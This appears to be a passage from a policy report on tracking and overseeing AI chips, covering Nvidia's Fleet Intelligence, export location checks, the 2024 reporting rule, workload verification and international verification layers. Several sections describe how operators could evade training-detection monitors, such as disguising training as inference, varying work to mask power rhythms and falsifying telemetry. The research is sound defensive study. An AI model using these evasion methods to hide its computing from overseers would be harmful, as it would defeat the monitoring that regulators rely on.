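
In May 2026, Nvidia made the service generally available as Fleet Intelligence. The company then began pressing customers to use it. Early that November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* described a report that cloud companies in the region would have to join Nvidia's monitoring program to qualify as official partners.

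The following week, Foster told MIT Technology Review that when he raised technical safeguards with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests to confirm this. Foster is a cosponsor of the bill and was recalling conversations with no written record, but his account is plausible because Nvidia had by then built a location tool. Since an engineer can think something feasible without thinking it wise, his account is evidence only against the SIA's claim that the checks may be infeasible, not against the arguments about security and trust.

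On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "non-US Neocloud providers." Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. Voltgrid News noted that the announcement gave no start date for the requirement. Nvidia also said it would continue its own inspections at customers' sites, create a chief compliance officer position and set up a national security team.

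The timing suggests that political pressure strongly influenced the decision. Congress was investigating Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, and Huang was due to testify three days later, so the company had good reason to show that it could police its own customers. Scott opened that hearing by asking whether companies like Nvidia could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight," according to Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*.

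Fleet Intelligence is disclosed software that can't shut down a chip, so Nvidia's requirement doesn't flatly contradict Reber's post. But the requirement weakens the case that foreign buyers won't tolerate a compulsory location check, because Nvidia now accepts that risk with some of its customers. Those customers may see little difference between a condition set by an American company and one set by the American government.

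It matters in practice whether the requirement comes from Nvidia or from the law. Nvidia can drop its own rule, make exceptions to it or enforce it loosely, and it loses revenue whenever it refuses to supply a customer. The rule also puts Nvidia at a disadvantage if competitors have no similar one, whereas a law would apply to them too.

Huang acknowledged some of these limits in his testimony. He said Fleet Intelligence would help detect and prevent smuggling, but that he had come to recognize that "no company alone can stop smuggling." He thought diversion was happening further along the supply chain, after Nvidia sold its chips to computer makers. Mollman and Feldman report that when Senator Andy Kim pressed Huang about companies that rent out computing power, he answered that it was hard to know the end users because "they're not my customers."

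### What Fleet Intelligence collects and who sees it

Fleet Intelligence uses a small program on each server to send measurements, including power use, temperature and errors, to a cloud service run by Nvidia. The service keeps an inventory of the customer's GPUs, reports faults, and uses attestation to check that the chips are genuine and haven't been tampered with. TechSpot reports that the software also checks whether servers are running the same drivers and settings.

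The tool verifies location by combining data from the server with communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Fleet Intelligence as a whole supports chips from the Hopper generation onward, so owners of H100s can use it to monitor them, but the location feature needs newer chips.

The customer sees the results on a dashboard, and Nvidia holds the data. Nvidia describes the tool as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits, which suggests that the bureau would see the results when it audited a customer rather than through a live feed. But Nvidia is an American company, so US authorities could use legal orders to demand the data. The arrangement might not do much to reassure a foreign customer who distrusts the US government.

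Fleet Intelligence also reveals more than the ping-based check that its maker's trade group opposed. A ping needs only a chip's identity and the time it takes to reply, while Fleet Intelligence also measures power use and performance, which show how hard the chip is working. Fleet Intelligence sends its data to a company rather than directly to a regulator, but a customer concerned mainly with privacy might reasonably prefer the ping.

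Nvidia's tool covers roughly 100,000 GPUs, fewer than Megaspeed alone reportedly imported. The new requirement will presumably raise that number, but it is aimed at cloud companies, so it may miss the shell companies and small resellers that smugglers also use. It would work much better if someone compared the chips each customer bought with those reporting to the service. Otherwise, a cloud company could install the tool on half its chips and send the rest to China.

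The software can also run inside the United States. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) describes it as free to Nvidia's data-center customers, with no limit by country, so a company in Virginia can install it on the same terms as one in Malaysia. Only the requirement treats them differently, and its wording is ambiguous. Because "non-US" describes the cloud provider rather than the data center's location, the requirement, read literally, could cover a foreign company's data center in Virginia and leave out an American company's data center in Malaysia.

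## What oversight of AI computing inside the United States would need

To oversee AI computing inside the United States, a regulator would need to know where the AI chips are, who owns them, who is using them and what they are computing. Export enforcement is mostly about location, but domestic oversight would be mostly about what the chips compute, because moving a chip from Virginia to Texas breaks no export rule and doesn't affect the model it trains.

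Knowing where a chip is or who owns it doesn't reveal who is using it or what for. Suppose a cloud company owns 20,000 chips in Ohio and rents them to a start-up. A ping could confirm that the chips are near Columbus, and sales records would identify the cloud company. Neither would reveal the start-up's name, or whether it was training a new model or running a finished one for its customers (inference).

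Avellar and Grunewald divide export checks into those on location, users and uses. They rate the best location checks above any check on users or uses. Export enforcement may therefore give a domestic regulator good tools for finding chips but weaker ones for learning how the chips are used.

### The reporting rules of 2023 and 2024

The federal government has already tried to collect some of this information. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to require reports from two groups (Federal Register, 2023). Companies developing the most powerful general-purpose models had to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results, and who held the models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing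 power.

The order set a threshold for each group until Commerce could write its own:

- A model counted if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences.
- A cluster counted if its machines were in a single data center, had network links of over 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second.

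The model threshold measures total computation, while the cluster threshold measures computing speed. A slow cluster can do as much computation as a fast one if it runs for longer.

The order also told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models, and to make their foreign resellers verify customers' identities. It did not require similar reports on American customers who rented chips, though an American company training a large enough model would have had to report it directly.

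In January 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as likely developers. That September it proposed a permanent rule, published in the Federal Register (2024). The rule would have required companies to notify BIS every quarter of any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including any planned for the next six months, and then to answer its questions within 30 days. The proposal raised the network threshold to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that a cluster's machines be in a single data center. BIS estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that the reports would take them about 5,000 hours a year in total.

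President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS had made the rule final. The proposed rule shows that the government could design domestic reporting without export-enforcement technology, but the rule would have relied on the companies' own figures. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the United States, the European Union and Britain have all relied on self-reporting, and that none has an independent technical way to check the figures.

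### What would carry over from export enforcement

An export-enforcement system could have five main parts, and some would be much more useful at home than others:

| Part | What it shows | Would it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation keys | Which chip is answering | Yes, chips sold at home have them too |
| Landmark servers | Roughly where a chip is | Yes, but they would add little |
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip and where it should be | Yes, with legal power to collect domestic records |
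| Duty to report | Whatever the rule requires | Only the procedure, because the reports would need different contents |
| Accredited auditors | Any of the four things, depending on their access | Yes, once an accreditation system exists |

Attestation keys would probably be the most useful technical part. A key lets a regulator check that a message came from a particular chip, though it doesn't show where the chip is or what it is doing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes how a chip could use its key to sign readings from a built-in meter, such as a count of its clock cycles. The signature would prove that the reading came from the chip and that nobody had changed it since, but not that the meter was accurate, so the meter would also need protection from tampering.

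Landmark servers would be the least useful. A ping can show that a chip is in northern Virginia rather than Oregon, but a regulator could usually learn this from the data center's address. Pings might still expose a company that lists chips at one site but runs them at another far away.

A registry would be more useful at home because it would count chips. It would also help a regulator spot incomplete reports. A company that wanted to understate the size of a training run on 100,000 chips could submit genuine signed readings from only 80,000 of them. A regulator with a registry would notice that the other 20,000 had sent nothing. Ansari expects registries could be ready in the near term, partly because few factories make advanced chips. However, the latest published draft of the Chip Security Act gives the Commerce Department no clear power to collect such records from American companies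 that only buy and use chips.

The bill's reporting requirement would need the most rewriting. It would cover chips that have gone to the wrong place or user, but a domestic regulator would need reports on the size of clusters and training runs. BIS drafted a rule requiring such reports in 2024. BIS could reuse its staff and its procedures for handling confidential reports, but not the bill's requirement.

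Auditors could do almost the same work in the United States as abroad, since counting chips in a Virginia data center is much like counting them in a Malaysian one. Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to accredit private auditors so that enforcement doesn't depend entirely on government staff, but no accreditation system exists yet. Their proposed audits of how much computing each cloud customer receives would be directly useful for domestic oversight. Auditors would calculate this from a cloud company's billing records and its logs of which customers used which chips.

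A customer could avoid notice by splitting its work among several cloud companies. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest that cloud companies share information, as banks do to detect fraud. Sharing this information would help a regulator find large users, but it would reveal more about customers than answering pings would.

### A worked example

The audit uses a simple formula for the amount of computing:

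operations = peak operations per second per chip × number of chips × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. It is well below 100 percent in large training runs because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

Suppose an American company has a cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second. The cluster's peak speed is then 10²⁰, exactly the threshold in the 2023 order. BIS's proposed rule covered only clusters above 10²⁰, so it would not have applied to this one. At 40 percent utilization, the cluster performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. A training run at that speed would reach the order's other threshold, 10²⁶ total operations, in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

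The cluster's location doesn't appear anywhere in this calculation. The number of chips does, and it gives the regulator a ceiling on how much training the company could have done. Each further piece of information brings the estimate closer to what actually happened:

| What the regulator knows | Most runs of 10²⁶ operations possible in a year |
|---|---|
| The cluster is in Virginia | No limit |
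| It has 100,000 chips of this type | 31 |
| It runs at 40 percent utilization | 12 |
| It spends a quarter of its working time on training | 3 |

A registry or a sales record could supply the number of chips, and the owner's logs could supply their utilization. The share of computing used for training is harder to determine, because the registry entry would look the same whether the company used the whole cluster for training or for inference.

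The regulator would have to know which computations belonged to which model, not just the total amount of training, because the order's threshold applied to each model separately. A company that performed 3 × 10²⁶ training operations in a year might have trained one model well above the threshold or a thousand models far below it.

The cluster threshold would also have missed some large training runs. A company with 50,000 of these chips would have been at half the threshold, but it could have trained a model past 10²⁶ operations in 58 days. A company could also have rented 10,000 chips from each of ten cloud companies, and those rentals alone wouldn't have made any cloud company's cluster reportable. The order still required the developer to report the run, but if the developer didn't, the cluster reports wouldn't have revealed it.

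A threshold counted in operations is also ambiguous unless it specifies numerical precision, because chips calculate faster with less precise numbers. Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* pointed out that the order didn't specify a precision. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so the cluster threshold could have meant roughly 100,000 H100s or roughly 50,000. BIS's proposal didn't settle this, although it excluded sparsity, a technique that raises a chip's rated speed by skipping some of the zeros in a calculation.

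### Telling training from other work

Only workload verification could show what the company had done with its cluster. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) likewise call chip registries and location checks "insufficient unless the regulator understands what the chips are doing."

Researchers tested whether a monitor could recognize training without seeing the model or its data. Once a second, their software read nine measurements that Nvidia GPUs already provide, including power draw, temperature and memory use. They used these readings to build a classifier, a program that distinguishes training from inference and from other work such as scientific simulation. It was right 98.2 percent of the time across nine GPU models.

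The method works partly because training uses more energy than inference. In inference, the chip runs data forward through the model to produce an answer. In training, it must also work backward through the model to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward step. Training on a given amount of text therefore takes about three times as much computing as processing it. A developer can spread out the extra work or mix it with other tasks, but can't eliminate it.

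Rahman and Tajdari then tried to defeat their own monitor. Over five rounds, they devised 20 families of disguises, such as mixing training with large amounts of inference, and retrained the classifier after each round. On the hardest disguises that it hadn't been trained on, its accuracy was between 43 and 87 percent. It did much better when the training used several GPUs at once, which is encouraging because all frontier training does. But their largest machines had eight GPUs, so the results may not hold for a cluster of 100,000.

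The results also assume that the measurements are genuine. A cloud customer usually can't change them, but the owner of the hardware could replace them with false ones. To prevent this, the chip would have to protect the measurements from tampering and sign them with its key, and the monitoring software would need similar protection. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the remaining problem is mainly hardware security.

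A power meter outside the servers could avoid this problem. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for detecting training from a whole facility's electricity use. In a typical large training run, all the chips process some data, exchange results and then start the next step together, so the facility's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. The method tracks this rhythm even when its pace drifts. In simulations where the operator did not try to hide the training, it detected at least 96 percent of training runs, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases.

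They also simulated eight ways of hiding the rhythm, and only one worked. An operator could hide training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations by varying the amount of work in each step very widely. Over a full day, the method still detected at least 87 percent of these runs. In small experiments, varying the work this way also meant that the operator needed 93 to 267 percent more computing to get an equally good model. If the same were true of large runs, a 29-day run on the example cluster would take 56 to 106 days.

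These are strong results for such a simple instrument, but it is uncertain whether the method would work as well in a real data center with several tenants. Researchers are also studying more detailed physical signals, as in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026). *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines the current a GPU draws and cites recordings from an H200 in which someone hid episodes of training inside declared inference.

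### Mechanisms that would prove or limit what a chip does

Recognizing that a cluster is training a model doesn't show how large the model is or whether the developer tested it for safety. Several proposed mechanisms would provide stronger evidence or let a regulator enforce a limit.

Verifiable training would let a developer prove facts about a training run without handing over the model. In one version, the chips periodically record a fingerprint of the model's weights. An inspector can later choose a segment of the run, repeat it on a trusted computer and check that the result matches the next fingerprint. In another version, a protected area of the chip runs an agreed test and signs the result, so the regulator learns whether the model passed but never sees its weights. Nvidia already has a tool that attests eight GPUs in one machine, but overseeing a frontier training run requires the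 same assurance across many thousands of GPUs.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes a digital license to operate that allows a chip to perform a set number of operations. A meter on the chip counts them, and when the license runs out, the chip slows down or stops until its owner gets a new license. Each license would name a specific chip and have a higher number than the one before, so an owner couldn't copy a license to another chip or reuse an old one.

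In the worked example, a run of 10²⁶ operations requires 10²¹ from each of the 100,000 chips. If each license allowed a chip 10²⁰ operations, the company would need ten rounds of licenses to finish the run, and the regulator could refuse to issue the next round. A license wouldn't reveal what the chip was computing, though. Licensing would also effectively be a kill switch, with the security risks that Nvidia warned about in 2025.

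Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees are the most ambitious proposal. A second processor would sit beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure and monitor everything that went in and out. It could count operations, keep signed records of training or enforce rules that a regulator updated later. If someone opened the enclosure, the processor could erase its secret keys or permanently disable the AI chip. Ansari notes that nobody has published how much this design would slow the AI chip.

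Ansari rated the maturity of these and other mechanisms in April 2026. "Near-term" means a mechanism needs engineering work but no fundamental research, and "requires R&D" means it is plausible but has no working prototype.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Deployable now |
| Ping-based location checks | Near-term |
| Chip registry | Near-term |
| Workload classification | Deployable now with cooperative cloud companies, near-term against evasion |
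| Power monitoring | Deployable now for rough detection, near-term for identifying AI work |
| Meter that counts operations on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Verifiable training | Requires R&D |
| Licenses to operate | Requires R&D |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Requires R&D |

The ratings for classification and power monitoring may already be slightly too cautious. Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested classifiers against deliberate evasion or measured how often power monitoring raises false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari published their tests of evasion two months later, and Kimpson and colleagues measured false alarms in simulation that October.

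The mechanisms that require R&D are much further away. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If companies started at the end of 2026, the mechanisms wouldn't be widespread until mid-2032 at the earliest. Export location checks would do little to shorten this timeline, because the ping method uses keys that chips already have and requires no new meters or enclosures.

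Domestic regulators might not need the most secure versions. Verification of a treaty between rival governments would have to withstand intelligence agencies with their own chip laboratories. An American company has much less freedom to cheat, since its employees could report it and prosecutors could charge its executives. Ansari suggests that cooperative companies could use the performance counters already in their chips, even though these were designed for finding faults and an owner could falsify them. A regulator could make falsification harder by comparing the counters with electricity use and billing records.

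### Whether the government needs chips to report at all

One objection, which is strong for the largest sites, is that the government can already find large data centers and ask their owners what they are doing. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so the chips in the example cluster would need 70 megawatts, and the rest of the servers and the cooling would probably bring the site to well over 100. A company can't easily hide a facility of that size, because it needs building permits, a large grid connection and a contract for electricity. A White House order on speeding up data-center construction similarly defines a data center project as one that adds more than 100 megawatts of demand for AI work.

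The government has also had strong powers to collect information. BIS based its 2024 proposal on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to keep American industry ready to support national defense. According to the Federal Register notice, the act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise," inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. Revoking the executive order didn't repeal the act, although Congress has to renew most of it periodically. With at most 15 companies above the thresholds, BIS could have questioned each one directly.

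These powers would show where large clusters are and who owns them at least as well as pings and a registry would. With a subpoena, a regulator could also learn who was using the clusters, because cloud companies keep billing records for every customer. The regulator could also obtain evidence of what the chips were computing, such as training logs and employees' testimony. Kimpson and colleagues' results suggest that a regulator who doubted that evidence might be able to check some of it with just a power meter, without any change to the chips.

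The objection is weaker for smaller sites. A cluster of 10,000 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations, the European Union's threshold, in the same 29 days. It would need perhaps 15 megawatts, so its power use wouldn't distinguish it from many ordinary data centers. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, so runs of this size could matter more over time. Some companies have also trained models across several distant sites over ordinary Internet connections. Ansari reports that the largest of these had about 10 billion parameters, or weights, far fewer than frontier models have. If the method improved, permits and power contracts would reveal less, and a registry would be more useful.

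Questions and subpoenas are also slow. Under BIS's proposal, a company that hid its plans could have started and finished a 29-day run between two quarterly reports. An honest company would have reported the run up to six months in advance, so the gap matters only if the regulator expects some companies to lie.

How much a company would gain by lying depends on the rule. If it only has to report its training runs, it would gain little, because the government would keep the reports confidential anyway, and it would risk prosecution. If the rule instead capped the size of training runs, a company that cheated could train a better model than its competitors. The government would then have much more reason to want measurements that the company couldn't alter, and it could build on attestation keys and a registry to get them.

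## Three routes by which the checks could come to apply at home

Export checks might spread to American data centers without anyone having planned it. The argument for expecting this has four premises:

1. Chip makers will ship the same chips and firmware everywhere, so American data centers will have the capability too.
2. Switching it on there will be cheap.
3. Governments use capabilities that are cheap to use.
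4. The result would be meaningful oversight.

The first two premises are mostly right, but the last two are much weaker.

Chip makers will probably build the same capability into the chips they sell everywhere. Nvidia's recent chips have attestation keys wherever the company sells them, and American customers can install Fleet Intelligence too. Nvidia designed a separate product, the H20, when export rules made it worthwhile, but it would gain little from maintaining a second version of its firmware to leave out a location check. Chips sold in the United States could still lack the check if exporters comply with the Chip Security Act through inspections or company statements, as later drafts allow, because neither method puts anything on the chip that an American regulator could switch on.

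Domestic checks would also cost little. North America needs only a few landmark servers, and a registry would cover only a tiny share of the chip industry. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* cites an estimate that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced in 2023. Getting owners to participate would be harder, since they would have to open their firewalls and report the chips they own.

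Asking companies about their computing would be cheaper still. BIS expected its 2024 reporting rule to take 5,000 hours a year. At an illustrative rate of $200 an hour, that time would cost companies $1 million, less than half the lowest estimate for running a worldwide landmark network.

This comparison counts against the third premise. The reporting rule cost little, but President Trump revoked the order behind it, so cost was hardly the obstacle. An agency uses a capability only if it wants the information and has the legal power to demand it.

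The fourth premise is the weakest if the checks cover only location. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that declared uses of large-scale computing follow the rules and checking that nobody is using large amounts of computing in secret. A registry backed by pings would help with secret uses by making chips harder to hide, but it would do very little to check declared uses, which requires workload verification.

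Domestic oversight would therefore need a deliberate decision. The Commerce Department could stretch its existing powers, Congress could pass a new law, or the United States could join an international agreement that covered its own chips.

### What export law reaches inside the United States

BIS gets most of its power over AI chips from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act covers exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries, along with a few ways Americans might help foreign weapons programs or intelligence services. Every chip in the United States is "subject to" BIS's regulations, but a company in Virginia needs no license to buy an H100, train a model on it or sell it to a company in Texas.

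Export law covers some conduct inside the United States when it has a foreign connection. A seller breaks the law by selling a chip to an American buyer knowing that the buyer will smuggle it abroad. An engineer in California who shows controlled chip designs to a foreign citizen may need a license for a "deemed export," although renting that person time on a finished chip doesn't count as a deemed export.

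Services can also fall under the rules. Avellar and Grunewald describe BIS's position that Americans who help train AI models for an organization based in an arms-embargoed country may need a license if they know the work will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A cloud company in Ohio could therefore violate export controls without shipping a chip abroad. The Remote Access Security Act, which is before Congress, would give BIS clearer power over remote use of advanced chips. Depending on its final wording, it could cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Ohio.

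These rules give American cloud companies reasons to learn who their foreign customers are and what those customers are doing, but give BIS no comparable reason to ask about an American laboratory that trains models for its own use.

The "enhancements" in the Chip Security Act probably wouldn't change this, because the June 2026 version lets Commerce require them only when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad. Export licenses are a less direct route. A company has no right to a license, so BIS can attach conditions to one, and these could cover what the company does at home. Suppose an American cloud company wants to send 20,000 chips to its data center in Malaysia. BIS could approve the shipment on the condition that the company register all its chips, including 200,000 in Ohio. Courts would have limited power to intervene, because the 2018 law exempts BIS's export decisions from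 most of the usual judicial review.

BIS has already written export rules that depend on domestic totals. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required American companies with the broadest kind of approval to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. BIS couldn't have checked this without knowing roughly how much they had at home. The H200 rule similarly caps shipments to China at half of equivalent shipments to American users. Such totals reveal far less than a record of each chip's location and user, but the rules give an export agency a legitimate reason to count chips in the United States.

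A license condition would miss any company that never exports chips. It would also give BIS little leverage over companies that don't need a license, such as the American-headquartered buyers that the November 2026 rule exempts in five countries. BIS could defend a domestic inventory most easily if the inventory helped it detect chips leaving the country. A license condition that limited the size of training runs in Ohio would be much harder to defend, because the limit would have no obvious connection to exports.

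An administration that wanted domestic reporting could more simply revive the 2024 rule under the Defense Production Act. BIS sent its first survey about three months after President Biden signed his order.

### How a wiretap law came to cover the Internet

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) is an example of an agency extending a technical requirement well beyond its original targets. Congress passed it in 1994, when telephone companies were switching to digital equipment that the FBI feared it couldn't tap. The law required the companies to design their networks so that officials with legal authorization could intercept calls. It excluded "information services," a category that covered much of what people then did online.

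In 2004 the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to apply CALEA to the Internet. The commission agreed the next year, relying on a clause that let it cover any service that had replaced "a substantial portion" of local telephone service. It decided that broadband providers and many Internet telephone companies qualified. Universities and other opponents sued, citing the law's exclusion for information services. A federal appeals court sided with the commission by two votes to one in 2006, and the companies had to comply by May 2007.

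CALEA supports part of the expansion argument because an agency extended the law to new companies without another vote in Congress, even though it had an exclusion that seemed to protect them. The Chip Security Act's clause on domestic chips is weaker than that exclusion, since it provides only that nothing in the section directs Commerce to regulate chips in the United States.

However, the FCC had a flexible clause to rely on, and the June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act has no equivalent for domestic chips. CALEA was also a domestic law from the start. The FCC extended it to a new technology because calls were moving to the Internet and the FBI was losing access it already had, whereas BIS has no such access to domestic computing.

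The closest parallel in chip controls would be Chinese companies shifting from smuggling chips to renting them through the cloud, which would give BIS a reason to regulate their cloud access. Export rules could then apply to American data centers, but they would still concern foreign customers.

CALEA's growth also had a limit. From about 2010 the FBI sought similar access to other online services, including messaging, but that would have required a new law, and Congress didn't pass one.

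### Encryption controls that stayed foreign

US controls on encryption in the 1990s are a good counterexample. The government restricted exports of software with strong encryption because it wanted to read foreign communications, but Americans could use any encryption they liked at home. In 1996 President Clinton moved most of these controls to the Commerce Department, where the bureau now called BIS administered them.

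The controls did affect Americans, because companies dislike maintaining two versions of a product. Netscape offered Americans a browser with strong encryption and everyone else a weaker one, but many Americans used the weaker one because the stronger one took some trouble to get. An export rule can therefore change which products people use at home without any domestic law, much as the first premise of the expansion argument predicts.

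The government also tried to regulate encryption at home. In 1997 the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, urged Congress to guarantee investigators access to encrypted messages inside the United States, and the House Intelligence Committee approved a bill that would have required such access. The bill never became law, and in 2000 the Clinton administration instead loosened most of the export controls.

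Two cases can't establish how often controls spread, and the comparison with encryption is limited because millions of people used encryption, while oversight of AI training would directly affect a few very large companies. But in both cases, officials failed to expand a requirement when they needed a new law. The FCC succeeded with broadband because it already had the authority to do so.

### What the new AI bills would require

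Members of Congress have proposed several laws to regulate advanced AI inside the United States, and the main ones focus on models instead of chips. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that were under discussion in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

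| Proposal | Main sponsors | How it would oversee companies | Chip registry, location or workload checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent organizations evaluate models, with no binding federal safety standards | None mentioned |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | None mentioned |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators work inside companies and test models against federal standards | None mentioned |

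None of the three appears to use the tools of export enforcement. Hashim and colleagues don't mention a chip registry, a location check or workload verification in any of them. The original FRONTIER Act of July 2026 relied on documents describing each model, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The main measures in the SAFE AI sponsors' announcement are safety frameworks, incident reporting and greater transparency (Sara Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Summaries can leave out details, so the full texts could contain a minor provision about chips.

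The SAFE AI Act comes closest to creating a need for chip data. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, hold companies to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on "inputs to the development of frontier models." Computing power is one of the easiest inputs to measure.

If CAISI limited a company to 2 × 10²⁶ operations for its next model, the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example, which takes 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, would reach the limit on day 58. Location checks would not show whether the company had passed the limit, because they would give the same results on day 50 as on day 70. CAISI's evaluators would already be inside the company, so they could probably follow the run through its logs. They could check those logs against a registry or signed measurements.

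Most of the act's measures would take effect after 18 months. That would be enough time to plan a registry, but not to design new metering hardware and install it in most data centers.

Hardware monitoring has appeared in earlier proposals. Zvi Mowshowitz's *RTFB* discusses model legislation from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, that included provisions for monitoring and reporting on AI hardware. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would create a federal program to test advanced AI and require a plan for permanent oversight, including proposals for continuous, automated monitoring of AI hardware. Such monitoring is closer to domestic compute oversight than anything in the summaries of the three newer bills, but Congress would receive only a proposal for it.

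Safety groups haven't made chip monitoring a condition of their support for federal rules. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organizations sent Senate leaders a letter demanding, at minimum, binding government standards, mandatory independent evaluations, and freedom for states to pass stronger laws. The demands don't include a chip registry or location checks, although one signer, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, separately supports the Chip Security Act.

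Congress could apply the export checks domestically through a short law that lets Commerce collect registry information from anyone who owns more than a certain number of AI chips in the United States. Having checks already in place abroad would make the law easier to carry out but wouldn't make it inevitable, because lawmakers would be choosing it openly.

### Checks under an international agreement

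An international agreement could bring checks to American data centers because other countries would probably refuse inspections that the United States avoided. Some people in the industry want to prepare for such an agreement. According to the office of Whitesides, a California congressman, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies issued a statement in July 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

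*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes one possible tool, a registry like the one in the Chip Security Act. Owners would register their chips and locations with a central regulator, and the record would be updated with every sale. Members of an international agreement could also share a list of countries to which chip exports need a license from an international authority. But such an arrangement would be difficult to keep working if a member later decided to break it.

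The history of arms control supports Avellar and Grunewald's idea of using export enforcement as a trial. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) studies three types of nuclear agreement and recommends starting early with an incomplete verification system, along with legal powers and precedents that let governments close its gaps quickly once they have the political will. Harack (2025) likewise argues in *Verification for International AI Governance* that research and policy steps taken soon could reduce the costs and security concerns of later agreements.

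*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* argues more cautiously that researchers should create tools now that governments can later choose whether to use, because new hardware takes years to reach the market. The paper also suggests that governments might need fewer export restrictions if they could monitor what chips were doing, though they would have to be extremely confident in the monitoring before lifting any. China might then benefit from accepting checks, since its companies could buy better chips.

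A trial through export enforcement would teach engineers how often honest chips fail, how owners try to cheat and how many investigators a system needs. It would leave several requirements of a treaty unmet:

| What a treaty needs | What export checks could supply | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| A count of large collections of chips | Records of exported American chips | Chips inside the United States, smuggled chips and chips made in China |
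| Evidence of what declared chips are doing | Very little | Workload verification that keeps models and data secret |
| A verifier that both sides trust | Servers and keys that American companies control | Equipment and inspectors that both sides accept |

The verifier is the hardest part. Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit training runs, and a Chinese inspector pinged a chip in Virginia. The chip might return a valid signature, but Nvidia, an American company, issued the certificate that authenticates the chip's key. The US government could in principle order Nvidia to certify another key for a machine that gave false answers. An American inspector would have the same worry about a Huawei chip in Shenzhen.

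Landmark servers raise a similar problem. Avellar and Grunewald warn that anyone who controls a landmark can falsify its timings. BIS might reasonably trust servers that Nvidia runs, but a Chinese inspector would have much less reason to.

Baker and colleagues try to solve this with six largely independent layers of verification, so that no government has to rely entirely on another country's chips. The first layer uses security features inside the chips, and is the hardest to rely on when the supplier isn't trusted. Two other layers use separate devices. One is a network tap, which both sides would inspect before installing it. It would copy the data passing between chips so that analysts could compare it with the work the owner had declared. The other would use sensors to measure something like a data center's power use and estimate how much computing it had done, while trusted computers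 reran samples of the declared work.

Under the sensor method, the number of operations estimated from power readings has to match the total in the verified declarations. If the readings implied 10²⁶ operations in a month and the declarations accounted for only 6 × 10²⁵, inspectors would ask about the other 4 × 10²⁵.

The last three layers depend on people: whistleblower programs, employee interviews, and intelligence agencies. They need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government determined to cheat. Baker and colleagues think that any one of the six layers could verify compliance if governments fully developed it, but that it will probably remain possible to evade the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. They recommend pilot programs and tests in which experts try to defeat the equipment. They limit the system to uses of thousands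 of chips for several months, partly because unrestrained verification could expose sensitive information and concentrate power.

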